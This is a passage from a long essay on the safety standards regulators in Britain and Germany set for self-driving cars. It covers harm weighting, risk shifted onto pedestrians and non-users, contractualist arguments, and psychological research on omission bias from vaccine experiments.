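The Act would allow a standard above that of careful and competent drivers, but the draft sets the minimum as "equivalent" to theirs. Some people who answered an earlier call for evidence thought this too low for machines that never get tired. The Department for Transport replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. It also wanted to match a draft United Nations regulation, which has nearly the same wording and could take effect in early 2027. The department said a higher bar would probably delay the introduction of cars that might save lives. RAND had the same concern.

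### How the benchmark moves the bar

The average driver is a statistical average of careful people and people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. The following invented figures illustrate how much this matters.

| Human drivers | Miles driven | Deaths caused | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent | 9 billion | 40 | 4.4 |
| Drunk, distracted or reckless | 1 billion | 60 | 60 |
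| All drivers | 10 billion | 100 | 10 |

If self-driving cars drove all 10 billion miles as safely as the careful drivers, they would kill about 44 people, 56% fewer than average drivers would. The fleet that kills 60 would pass the German test but fail the British one. A German regulator could match the British standard by keeping the average driver as the benchmark and raising the harm weight to 2.25.

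The two ways of arriving at that bar need different defences, because only one of them, the extra weight on harm by machines, counts a death caused by a machine as worse than one caused by a person. British law already expects every driver to be careful and competent, and drivers who fall short can be prosecuted. In 2022 the government argued that self-driving cars should meet the same standard, which looks strict only because so many people fail to meet it.

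This is a fair answer to the charge that Britain applies a double standard, but it does not show that a regulator should reject the fleet that kills 60. The law governs how each driver behaves, but a regulator has to consider what would happen on the roads if she rejected the fleet. Drunk and reckless drivers would stay on the road, and 40 more people would die each year.

A better argument for the careful-driver benchmark is that the cars may replace careful drivers. In the invented example, the fleet kills 6 people per billion miles. Deaths would rise from 4.4 to 6 if it took over a billion miles from sober taxi drivers, but fall from 60 to 6 if it took over the billion miles driven by drunk, distracted and reckless people. So a city might reasonably reject the fleet as a replacement for its taxis and still welcome it for people who would otherwise drive home drunk from pubs. Britain's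 aim of better road safety overall would allow for this, because whether the cars improve safety depends on what would happen without them. But the Act also requires a fleet to meet the careful-driver standard.

How safe the roads would be without self-driving cars depends partly on political choices. *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (Lundgren, 2020) argues that current crash rates are a misleading benchmark because governments could make human driving much safer. Human error causes about 93% of American crashes, and alcohol accounts for about a third of those errors, speeding for 30% and distraction for 20%. Alcohol locks, automatic speed limits and devices that check whether the driver is paying attention could prevent many of these crashes. Lundgren therefore wants to compare self-driving cars with the human-driven cars of the future. This makes sense if a government is going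 to require the devices, but Lundgren admits that no country had made alcohol locks compulsory in all new cars, though they had been on sale for decades. In a country with no plans to require the locks, a regulator who rejected a fleet for being less safe than human drivers with alcohol locks would be comparing it with hypothetical drivers.

Britain also has to define a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and slowing down in bad weather. It decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, because it expects British fleets to be too small to give statistically reliable results for some time, and because crash figures are available only after a car is on the road. Dutch officials are considering a more concrete standard, which would compare a car with a person who drives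 well enough to train as a driving examiner.

Driving examiners can rely on behaviour because they already know a lot about people. Someone who drives well for 40 minutes will almost certainly recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's test car had driven its route many times and still failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. A self-driving car could show every behaviour on the British list during a test and still have a fault that no careful person has. The Department accepts that the cars may bring new kinds of risk, but it expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. The transport secretary will have to check that prediction against crash data in the annual reports that the Act requires.

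### Fewer deaths and new victims

Both countries also have to decide what to do about a fleet that makes the roads safer in total but more dangerous for some people. Suppose human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, while a self-driving fleet would kill 30 people in cars and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 20 to 30.

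Germany's licensing test covers only total harm, so the fleet passes. In Britain, the answer depends on the word "disproportionate". The transport safety charity PACTS (2024) reported that the government planned a principle to ensure that the cars did not make things worse for vulnerable road users. That principle would have ruled out the fleet. The 2026 draft instead tells makers to avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It does not explain what the increase must be proportionate to, so someone could argue that ten more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 50 fewer deaths in cars. Elsewhere in the draft, the Department for Transport writes that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group. If it means this, it should remove the word "disproportionate".

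Counting deaths by type of road user is a poor guide to who loses, however, because most pedestrians also travel by car. Suppose the region has a million people who all walk equally far, and 800,000 of them also ride in cars. With human drivers, someone who walks and rides has a yearly risk of death of 120 in a million. The fleet cuts this to 67.5, because the added risk on foot is much smaller than the reduction in the car. Someone who only walks sees the risk rise from 20 in a million to 30. Pedestrian deaths go up by ten, but eight of the ten are among people who also ride and are safer overall than before. Only the 200,000 who never ride have a real grievance, because about two more of them will die each year.

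A regulator who checked only for a rise in pedestrian deaths might therefore reject a fleet that made nearly every pedestrian safer. A regulator who looked only at the total would overlook those 200,000 people, many of whom may be too young, old or poor to use a car.

### What each person could accept

Contractualists judge a rule by whether it can be justified to each person it affects. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is permissible, roughly, if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object on their own behalf, but smaller objections from many people cannot together outweigh one person's larger objection.

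The result of the test depends heavily on when people object. After a year, each pedestrian the fleet has killed could object that the rule led to their death. Each person whom human drivers would have killed could object just as strongly to the opposite rule, and the test offers no obvious way to choose between these objections without counting the people on each side. Before the year begins, nobody knows who will be hurt, so people can object only to changes in their risk. If everyone's risk falls, everyone has a reason to accept the rule.

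The Ethics Commission used this reasoning to defend programming that reduces the number of victims, comparing it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. It wrote that the programming could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The Commission applied this condition to how cars behave in a crash, not to whether the state may license them, but the same reasoning bears on licensing. The fleet in the example would fail the condition because it could harm people who never ride but could not protect them.

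Such people should not have an automatic veto. If nobody's risk could rise, a council could not close a street to traffic, because the cars would use another street and raise the risk there. Scanlon's test avoids this problem because an objection counts only if it is reasonable given what other people would lose. Admitting the fleet adds 10 in a million to the risk of a person who only walks, but keeping it out leaves a person who also rides with a risk 52.5 in a million higher than if it were admitted. On risk alone, the rider has the stronger objection, so the test favours the fleet over human drivers.

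The regulator may have another choice, though. Suppose engineers can make the cars brake harder for pedestrians, which puts passengers in more danger. Call the original cars Fleet A and the modified cars Fleet B.

| | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in cars | 80 | 30 | 45 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 60 | 65 |
| Yearly risk for someone who walks and rides, per million | 120 | 67.5 | 76.25 |
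| Yearly risk for someone who only walks, per million | 20 | 30 | 20 |

A consequentialist who counts deaths chooses Fleet A. A contractualist compares the walker's loss under Fleet A, 10 in a million, with the rider's loss from having Fleet B instead, 8.75 in a million. The walker's objection is slightly stronger, so on this view the regulator should choose Fleet B, even though five more people will die each year. If Fleet B killed 50 people in cars instead of 45, the rider would lose 15 in a million and the contractualist would choose Fleet A.

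This result will trouble anyone who thinks the number of people affected matters. Riders outnumber walkers four to one in the example, but the test would give the same answer if only one person in the region never rode in a car. A defender can reply that deciding by numbers allows a majority to make itself safer by putting a few people at greater risk. Either way, the argument gives no reason to keep human drivers, because both groups can accept Fleet B in their place. It supports a limit on how a fleet may shift risk between people, and a fleet can meet that limit without reducing total deaths.

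### Whether users should bear more of the risk

So far the walker and the rider count equally, but only the rider has chosen to travel in a heavy machine. Scanlon thinks people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. Kauppinen builds on this to argue that self-driving cars should, by default, put their users at more risk than outsiders.

His main example is Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through a freak event. The car can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is not to blame, but he knew, or should have known, that using a car might one day create a situation like this, and he could have stayed at home without giving up much. Kauppinen concludes that Jerry has lost some of his right not to be harmed, while Janey has kept all of hers. Since Jerry's responsibility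 is slight, it would be fairest for the two to share the harm. A death cannot be shared, so Kauppinen suggests that the car select at random, perhaps with a four in five chance of crashing into the ravine and one in five of hitting Janey.

A human driver in Jerry's position might be free to save herself, but Kauppinen thinks the programmer, who is choosing between two strangers, is not free to favour Jerry. He also thinks it is reasonable to ask users to accept a tiny chance of dying this way, which is a much smaller demand than asking a driver to steer into a ravine.

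The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that Jerry did only what other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck excuses Jerry from blame but doesn't make it fair for Janey to bear the harm from his trip. The Ethics Commission took a position between these two. It said that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't, but it also declined to require car users to give up their lives for others.

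Kauppinen's argument is weaker for users who had no good alternative. He accepts that someone driving a heart attack victim to hospital has a full excuse. A blind man who can get to work only by self-driving car should have the same excuse, but software cannot easily tell him from someone riding for pleasure. The argument also depends on Janey being an outsider. Most pedestrians use cars on other days, so a rule that shifts risk from pedestrians to passengers mostly moves it from the times when people walk to the times when the same people ride. The rule makes a lasting difference to people who never ride, who are also the people whose risk rises under Fleet A.

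Kauppinen thinks a driver should not swerve and kill a man on the pavement to save three drunk students who run into the road, since the students created the danger. Software cannot tell recklessness from bad luck at a glance, as people often can, so self-driving cars might save many lives and still not "save the right lives". Kauppinen counts this against using them where they mix with a lot of people, though he would accept some of these injustices if they were rare and the cars prevented enough harm.

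Cars probably very rarely face a crash in which they cannot stop but can choose whom to hit, and the people at risk differ in how responsible they are. A human driver in that position has perhaps a second to react, and few people judge anyone's responsibility in that time. The software would have to handle such cases much worse than human drivers do to justify keeping out a fleet that saves 40 lives a year.

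### Sharing the road with human drivers

For many years self-driving cars will share the road with human drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Brian Berkey discusses how the cars should treat those drivers. He imagines a bus on a cliff road that swerves around an animal and into the path of a self-driving car. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance that the bus goes over the cliff and all 31 people on board die. If the car steers into the rock wall, its one passenger has a 10% chance of dying and, if he survives, a 50% chance of serious injury.

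The first option would kill about 28 people on average, and the second would kill about 0.1 in the car, plus a small remaining risk to the bus. A car programmed to put its own passenger first would keep going. Few real crashes offer such a clear choice, but Berkey is mainly concerned with the overall pattern. A self-driving car can predict what a human driver will do and use this to protect its passengers, while the human driver has no time to do the same. If all self-driving cars did this, they would push risk onto people in ordinary cars. Those people would mostly be poorer, since self-driving cars are likely to be a luxury at first. Berkey therefore thinks it is unfair to program cars to systematically put their passengers first.

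Here the people at risk are motorists too, so they cannot claim innocence as Janey can. They complain instead that the fleet leaves them a larger share of the danger because they could not afford to join it. A regulator would miss this if she saw only that total deaths, or even deaths in cars, had fallen. She would have to count deaths in self-driving and ordinary cars separately.

Car makers are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Berkey cites a 2016 study in which most people preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers first. He argues that it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell such a car, but that once one does, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. A duty that lapses as soon as one competitor breaks it gives little protection to people in ordinary cars, so governments have good reason to make the rule binding on everyone.

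### What acceptable safety needs besides a lower total

Koopman and Widen think reducing total deaths is necessary but not sufficient. They would also require that a fleet shift no risk onto vulnerable groups, almost never drive negligently, follow the industry's own safety standards, keep each specific danger under control, and have a company accountable for its mistakes.

Koopman and Widen test relying on net risk with deliberately extreme examples. In one, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but the remaining deaths all happen because the cars roll through stop signs. Most people would find both fleets intolerable. They compare the stop-sign case with human offenders, writing that a person who has saved a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

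The comparison works well for assigning blame but less well for granting permits. A regulator who bans the stop-sign fleet brings back the human drivers who killed ten times as many pedestrians, whereas a court that convicts a reckless driver does not replace him with a more dangerous one. The examples are persuasive mainly because each fault looks easy to fix. Any competent engineer could make a car stop at a stop sign, and a maker who didn't bother would be wronging the people its cars killed. If the fault could not be fixed, it would be much harder to justify returning pedestrians to the greater danger. The school-bus case is different because the children's own risk may have risen, in which case they could object just as the people who only walk object to Fleet A.

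Some of the other requirements are ways of finding out whether the total will fall. Koopman and Widen recommend the industry's standards, for example, to gain confidence in a new fleet before it has driven far enough to prove its safety. Good enough evidence could justify relaxing these requirements, but the objection to shifting risk would remain even with perfect figures. Koopman and Widen often use "acceptable" to mean tolerable to the public. Public tolerance matters a great deal to a company's survival, but it does not settle what a regulator should permit, because people can reject a fleet for bad reasons.

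Their proposal to include crashes that are not the fleet's fault is more clearly about harm. They imagine robotaxis that brake so oddly that other cars rear-end them twice as often as usual. The law blames the driver behind every time, so a safety record that left out those crashes would look excellent, even though passengers are hurt just as badly whoever is to blame.

### Whether regulators should publish a number

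Neither Germany nor Britain has said in figures how many deaths it would accept. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that regulators of AI should do so, publicly and before anyone tests the system. The regulator would fix the highest acceptable probability of failure, written δ, and the conditions under which it applies. Testers would then estimate an upper limit *P* on how often the system really fails, and it would pass only if

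P ≤ δ

Levy and Perl stress that setting δ is a moral decision about how much risk people should bear, which engineers cannot work out from the machine. Governments make a similar decision when they set a speed limit, accepting some crashes in return for faster travel. If the regulator doesn't make this decision openly, a developer will make it while designing the system, and the people at risk will have no chance to object.

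Their own example shows how easily people can adopt a number without a moral argument for it. For an automatic braking system, they borrow aviation's limit of one critical failure in a billion hours. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles, which at an average of 30 mph is roughly one death in three million hours. If each failure killed one person, the aviation limit would make the cars about 330 times as safe as human drivers, and most failures do not kill anyone. The limit's use in aircraft does not show that it is right for cars, though it may be.

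The number would also be hard to test. Levy and Perl's method slightly alters images of pedestrians, for example by adding glare, and measures how often the software fails to recognise them. Their statistical bound would require more than two billion billion samples to estimate a failure rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence. Missing a pedestrian in an altered image is also only indirectly linked to road deaths. Britain is understandably reluctant to set a target it cannot yet measure.

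But a government can publish a limit before it can prove that a fleet meets it. Britain could, for instance, accept no more than 44 deaths where human drivers now cause 100, and no rise in risk for people who never use a car. The public could then argue about both figures, and the transport secretary could check the growing fleets against them. People who only walk cannot tell from the present draft whether the government would consider a 50% rise in their risk disproportionate.

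## Vaccine experiments and the bias towards inaction

If a government did publish a limit on deaths, some people would object that machines should have to meet a lower one than human drivers. Psychologists have studied a similar reaction to vaccines since 1990. Many attribute it to *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harmful acts as worse than equally or more harmful failures to act. If people demand a stricter bar because of the same tendency, and the tendency is a mistake, then the demand's popularity is no reason for a regulator to meet it.

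### Trading flu deaths for vaccine deaths

In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some of the children who received it. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most answers were well below 9. The reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk.

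Someone who accepts at most 5 deaths from the vaccine in place of 10 from the flu counts one vaccine death as equal to two flu deaths, a harm weight of 2. A regulator with the same weight would reject the fleet that kills 60 people where human drivers kill 100.

However, the figure of 2 hides a lot of variation. It leaves out the participants who were not reluctant, and an average can combine very different views. If one parent accepts 9 deaths and another accepts 1, their average is 5, but their harm weights are 1.1 and 10. Baron and Ritov's 1994 paper gives a better idea of the spread. They asked 41 people, recruited on an American campus, how likely they would be to vaccinate at four different levels of risk, with the flu again killing 10 unvaccinated children in 10,000.

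| Deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children | Participants who would probably refuse | Harm weight implied by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | above 10 |
| 5 | 34.1% | above 2 |
| 9 | 51.2% | above 1.1 |
| 13 | 75.6% | above 0.77 |

The typical participant therefore had a harm weight somewhere between 1.1 and 2. A vaccine with the fleet's record would kill 6 children for every 10 the flu would kill, and between a third and a half of the participants would have refused it. About one in eight would probably have vaccinated even if the vaccine killed 13, more than the flu would.

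Real parents gave similar answers. *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (Asch, Baron and colleagues, 1994) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or would refuse it. These parents were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. They were also more likely to show omission bias in test questions, even after the researchers controlled for this belief.

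The radio station KVNF (2015) reports the average answers to a question about an imaginary flu that kills 10 in 10,000. Parents who objected to the whooping cough vaccine would accept 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from a flu vaccine, and parents who vaccinated their children would accept 5.4. Those answers imply harm weights of about 4.2 and 1.9, so on average even the parents who vaccinated would have rejected the fleet.

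The survey does not show that omission bias made parents refuse vaccines. A parent who had already turned down one vaccine might give a low number for another to be consistent. The sample was also unusual, since every family subscribed to a magazine that had covered the dispute, and nearly half did not reply.

### When the vaccine kills the same children

If the imaginary vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000, it saves about 10 from dying of flu, but nearly all of the 5 it kills would otherwise have lived. Ritov and Baron also tried a version in which the vaccine saved 5 children and killed only those who would have died of flu anyway, and the bias shrank sharply.

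The vaccine kills in both versions, and the total number of deaths is the same. Many participants seem to have objected to it killing children who would otherwise have been safe. New victims matter in the same way to people who judge a fleet by how it shifts risk. In the fleet example, 50 of the 60 people killed are new victims, so this objection would apply to most of the deaths.

This is still an odd reaction for a parent. In both versions, vaccination cuts her child's risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, and nobody can tell beforehand which children will die. The versions differ only in hindsight, to someone who knows what would have happened to each child without the vaccine.

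Baron and Ritov write that their 1994 experiment replicated this result, but they made a different change, telling participants that the vaccine killed nobody and sometimes failed to prevent the flu. People were again more willing to vaccinate. However, a vaccine that merely fails does no harm of its own, so this experiment cannot show whether it matters who the victims are.

### Why acts seem worse

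One explanation is that people treat doing nothing as normal and compare everything else with it. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, give the example of two investors. Paul considers selling his shares but keeps them, and finds he would have done better to sell. George sells his and finds he would have done better to keep them. George will feel worse, because he can easily imagine having kept his shares. When Baron and Ritov gave a similar story to 62 Israeli students, 68% thought the investor who had not switched would feel better than the one who had, although both ended up with the same money. When the decision had turned out well, more students expected the one who had switched to feel better, so inaction seems to weaken both regret and satisfaction.

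Another explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. If doing nothing is the starting point, children killed by the vaccine are losses and children saved from the flu are gains. A parent who counts losses double will vaccinate only if

2 × (deaths from the vaccine) < (deaths from flu prevented)

With 10 flu deaths, she accepts at most 5 vaccine deaths, which was the average limit among the reluctant participants. Loss aversion could also explain why the bias shrank when the vaccine and the flu would kill the same children, since that makes it harder to count gains and losses separately. But it cannot explain why some people would accept no risk at all, unless they gave no weight to the lives saved.

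People may also see acts as stronger causes than omissions. Spranca and colleagues told 57 students about John, a tennis player who hopes that his opponent Ivan will eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when Ivan orders it himself. Two-thirds of the students thought saying nothing was less bad. Of the 26 who judged this way and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that John did more to cause the illness when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their judgement.

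A parent has the same excuse when a child dies of flu, because the virus is an obvious cause of death apart from anything she did. Spranca and colleagues think this is an illusion, since what matters for a decision is whether another choice would have changed the result. But Woollard's test for doing harm also depends on whether an unbroken chain of facts leads from someone's behaviour to the harm. The students used roughly the distinction Woollard defends, so its presence in their answers doesn't show whether it is a mistake.

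Fear of blame is a less respectable motive for inaction. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* reports that parents with a stronger omission bias expected to be more to blame if their child suffered side effects from a vaccine than if the child caught a preventable disease. Officials have the same incentive, because the public can see who was harmed by something they permitted but not who was harmed by a refusal. This may explain why a regulator would be cautious, but it doesn't give the people at risk a reason to want a cautious regulator.

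### Evidence against a general bias

In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) doubt that most people are reluctant to vaccinate at all. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine were equally risky, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Anyone who makes that choice has a harm weight no higher than 1.

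Connolly and Reb think earlier researchers measured reluctance in a way that made it look more common than it was. Participants were asked to name the highest death rate they would accept, which is a strange task, and some may have given a low number simply to sound careful. Connolly and Reb also found that people's choices depended on how much regret they expected to feel after a bad outcome, which led some to refuse the vaccine and others to accept it. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

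In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) responded with new experiments that still found the bias. They conceded that people differ a great deal and that some prefer to act, but argued that the bias matters even if only a substantial minority has it. That is reasonable where a minority can block a policy or bring back a disease. They also concluded that the bias depends less on whether someone acts than on whether they cause harm directly or indirectly. If so, it should be weaker when people judge a regulator, who only signs the permit, than when they judge the carmaker.

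People may also choose differently when they decide for others. Patient Care's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices* describes a study in which 2,399 people imagined a flu with a 10% risk of death and a vaccine with a 5% risk. 48% would have taken the vaccine themselves, 57% would have given it to their child, 63% would have advised a patient to have it, and 73% would have vaccinated large numbers of patients. Everyone who refused was applying a harm weight of at least 2, so about half the participants did this when deciding for themselves, but only about a quarter did when they were in a position like a regulator's. Spranca and colleagues had found no significant difference of this kind among 48 students, so the pattern may not be reliable.

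*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found that people rated harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions by about 0.45 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person rating a harmful act is harsher than about 67% of people rating a harmful omission, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 56% to 78%.

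The effect is probably real but could be small. Some tests suggested that studies without an effect were less likely to be published, although the effect remained after most corrections for this. It was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions, and setting a safety bar is a decision. *g* also cannot be converted into a harm weight, because it measures how far apart two sets of ratings are, not how many deaths a person would accept to avoid causing one.

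In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis experiment with 313 Americans, along with one about a witness who misleads the police. Each participant saw only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the act and the omission side by side. Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral than the omission, by about 0.45 standard deviations.

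But they also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more. Almost everyone agrees that intentions matter to blame, so some of the difference may be reasonable. Spranca and colleagues had dealt with this by using a version of the story in which John was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it. Of the 33 students who then saw no difference in intention, 10 still judged the act to be worse. Jamison and colleagues also found that people expected more regret after inaction than after action, the opposite of what the story of the two investors suggests.

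John and the witness want to hurt someone, so the replication shows that people reliably distinguish acts from omissions when they judge someone with bad motives. It is weak evidence about how they would judge a machine's errors, because a company that sells self-driving cars does not want to hurt anyone.

### Horowitz's argument against the rescue cases

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a moral intuition is no evidence for a claim because people would have the intuition whether or not the claim were true. If loss aversion, for example, would make people feel that causing a death is worse than allowing one even if it weren't, then the feeling is no evidence that it is worse. Someone who defends a stricter bar by appealing to that feeling would need a different argument. The right harm weight could still be above 1, but the feeling would be no reason to think so.

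Tamara Horowitz made this argument against Quinn, who drew on cases about rescuers to defend the rule against doing harm. *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (Horowitz, 1998) relied on *prospect theory*, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and describing a choice differently can move that point.

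Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example is a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Most took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Most took the gamble, although the two groups' options differed only in wording.

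In *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, Dreisbach (2012) explains how Horowitz applied this to the rescuers. In the first case, they can save either five people from drowning or one person elsewhere. At least one person will die whatever they do, so Horowitz takes one death as the reference point. Saving the five is then a gain of five lives. Saving the one means four more deaths than expected and one life saved, a net loss of three. In the second case, the rescuers can reach the five only by killing someone. The reference point is now that this person lives and the five die, so killing him is a loss and saving them is a gain. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, they will refuse to kill him without needing any moral rule.

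The numbers do not fit very well. For loss aversion alone to rule out killing one person to save five, people would have to weigh losses more than five times as heavily as gains. The reluctant participants in the flu experiment weighed losses about twice as heavily on average, and at that rate the rescuers should go ahead. Horowitz also uses a different reference point for each case. Unless the theory predicts which reference point people will use, it can be made to fit almost any intuition.

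Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, replied that the distinction between harming and not aiding is not the same as the one between losing and failing to gain. A drowning swimmer whom nobody rescues loses her life, just as someone whom a driver runs over does. Horowitz can call the swimmer's death a failure to gain only by treating her as already dead, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that unless they already believed that the potential rescuers had not caused the danger.

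Kamm's reply depends partly on a method that gives judgements about cases a lot of authority. In *Off Her Trolley*, Norcross quotes Kamm's advice not to dismiss such a judgement as an error just because it conflicts with a simple principle. A debunker will answer that the psychological evidence is a further reason to suspect the judgement. Kamm returned to Kahneman and Tversky in a 2007 book, but Lawlor, a mostly sympathetic reader, found the chapter on them disappointing (*F.M. Kamm, Intricate Ethics*).

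Colombo's *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (2018) suggests that the wording of the disease problem changes whether people think they are doing harm or allowing it. People may read "400 people will die" as something the chosen programme does to them, and gamble to avoid causing deaths. If Colombo is right, the distinction between doing and allowing helps to produce the framing effect, so the framing effect can't explain the distinction away.

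van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, objects that Horowitz overlooks what people do with their intuitions after having them. Nobody who learns that the two disease problems are identical goes on insisting that the wording matters. Many people who think hard about killing and letting die, on the other hand, still believe that the difference matters and can say why. This is a fair defence of arguments such as Woollard's, which starts from people's claims over their own bodies and would survive the loss of a few examples. It is less help to someone whose only reason for a stricter bar is that machine-caused deaths feel worse.

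Evidence is divided on whether people with firm moral rules show omission bias. *Protected Values* studied people who held some values to be absolute, for instance about pollution or endangered species. Those who held such values strongly showed no framing effects, while others showed large ones, which seems to count against the view that framing produces moral rules. The people with strong absolute values also showed no omission bias, but Baron and Ritov's *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009) found, as earlier work had, that absolute values and omission bias go together.

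### What the word "bias" takes for granted

Spranca and colleagues openly assume that acts and omissions with the same intentions and results are morally equal, so they call people biased for judging the act to be worse. They define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, including unselfish ones. But if one of John's goals is never to poison anybody, he can achieve it by keeping quiet. So the students' judgements count as errors only if consequentialists are right.

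One argument the researchers give for their assumption comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought that the main difference between acts and omissions is how many ways there are to bring about the result. John can make Ivan ill by saying only a few things, but he can fail to warn him while doing almost anything. Since nobody thinks that this number matters morally, Bennett concludes that the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't either. This follows only if he is right about the main difference, and philosophers such as Quinn and Woollard draw the line elsewhere. Spranca and colleagues also grant that their results do not show that people should think differently, since a simple rule against harmful acts might lead to better judgements overall than trying to calculate consequences.

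Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, suggest one reason why a rule of punishing harmful acts more than omissions could be useful. Usually only one person drops a piece of litter, while dozens walk past without picking it up, so it is easier to punish the one who dropped it. They tested this in a game played for money, in which some players could take from a victim and others could pay to repair the loss. In one version, the damage required two harmful acts but only one omission, so punishing the omission was the cheaper way to prevent it. Players still preferred to punish the acts, although many punished both. A consequentialist could defend the rule for litter, but would have little reason to apply it to self-driving cars, because their makers and regulators are few and well known.

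### Mistakes on either view

A parent who refuses a vaccine that would halve her child's risk of death is making a mistake on almost any moral view. A rule against harming one person to help another does not apply, because the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease. A rule strict enough to forbid the vaccine would also forbid surgery that kills 5 patients in 100 when the untreated disease would kill 10.

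Some of the other results show people making errors, whether or not one accepts consequentialism. Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2000), a reprint of the 1990 paper, reports that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that the vaccine was dangerous only for a particular group of children, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could show which children belonged to the group. Hearing that the flu was dangerous only for a similar group made no difference. Brown, Kroll and colleagues (2010), in *Omission bias and vaccine rejection by parents of healthy children*, asked 142 British parents to rate an imaginary disease and an imaginary reaction to a vaccine. The parents rated nearly every effect as worse when it came from the vaccine. Even someone who thinks it worse to cause a fever than to allow one should not expect the fever itself to be worse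 because a vaccine caused it.

People also tend to prefer inaction when nobody could be wronged. Baron and Ritov's participants often rated staying in a pension fund as a better decision than switching, even when both choices led to the same rate of interest. *Explanations of deontological responses to moral dilemmas* includes an argument that this similarity between moral and financial choices is a sign that the moral judgements also come from poor thinking. But people might equally be extending a sound moral rule to pensions, where it doesn't apply.

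These errors matter most for people whom a self-driving fleet would make safer. Someone who travels by car and on foot, and whose total risk would fall, is in much the same position as the vaccinated child. If she rejects the fleet because it might kill her, her objection deserves no more weight than a parent's objection to the vaccine. Someone who only walks, and whose risk would rise, has no counterpart in the original flu experiment, because as far as anyone can tell in advance, that vaccine lowers every child's risk.

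Spranca and colleagues asked about a case more like his. A train is rolling towards three men, and a mechanic can switch it onto a track where it will endanger two others instead. A rule against doing harm applies here, because the two men would otherwise be safe. Yet only 2 of the 32 students who gave usable answers thought it better to leave the three in danger, and another 2 thought the choices equally good. In the flu experiment, 14 of 41 people would probably have refused a vaccine that halved their own child's risk. The samples are small and the questions differ, but reluctance to act was more common in the flu experiment, where the moral case for it was weaker.

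## Surveys of how safe people want self-driving cars to be

The vaccine experiments suggest why people might want a stricter bar for machines, but they don't measure how strict a bar people want for cars. Several research teams have tried to measure that, and their estimates of the harm weight range from barely above 1 to more than 5.

### Riding with a machine or a human driver

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reported three studies of Americans in *How safe is safe enough?*. In the first, 1,745 people imagined ordering a ride, half of them in a self-driving car and half with a human driver whose safety record the company had published. They then gave the smallest reduction in accidents, compared with the average driver, at which they would accept the ride. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer, the level at which RAND's most permissive policy would allow sales.

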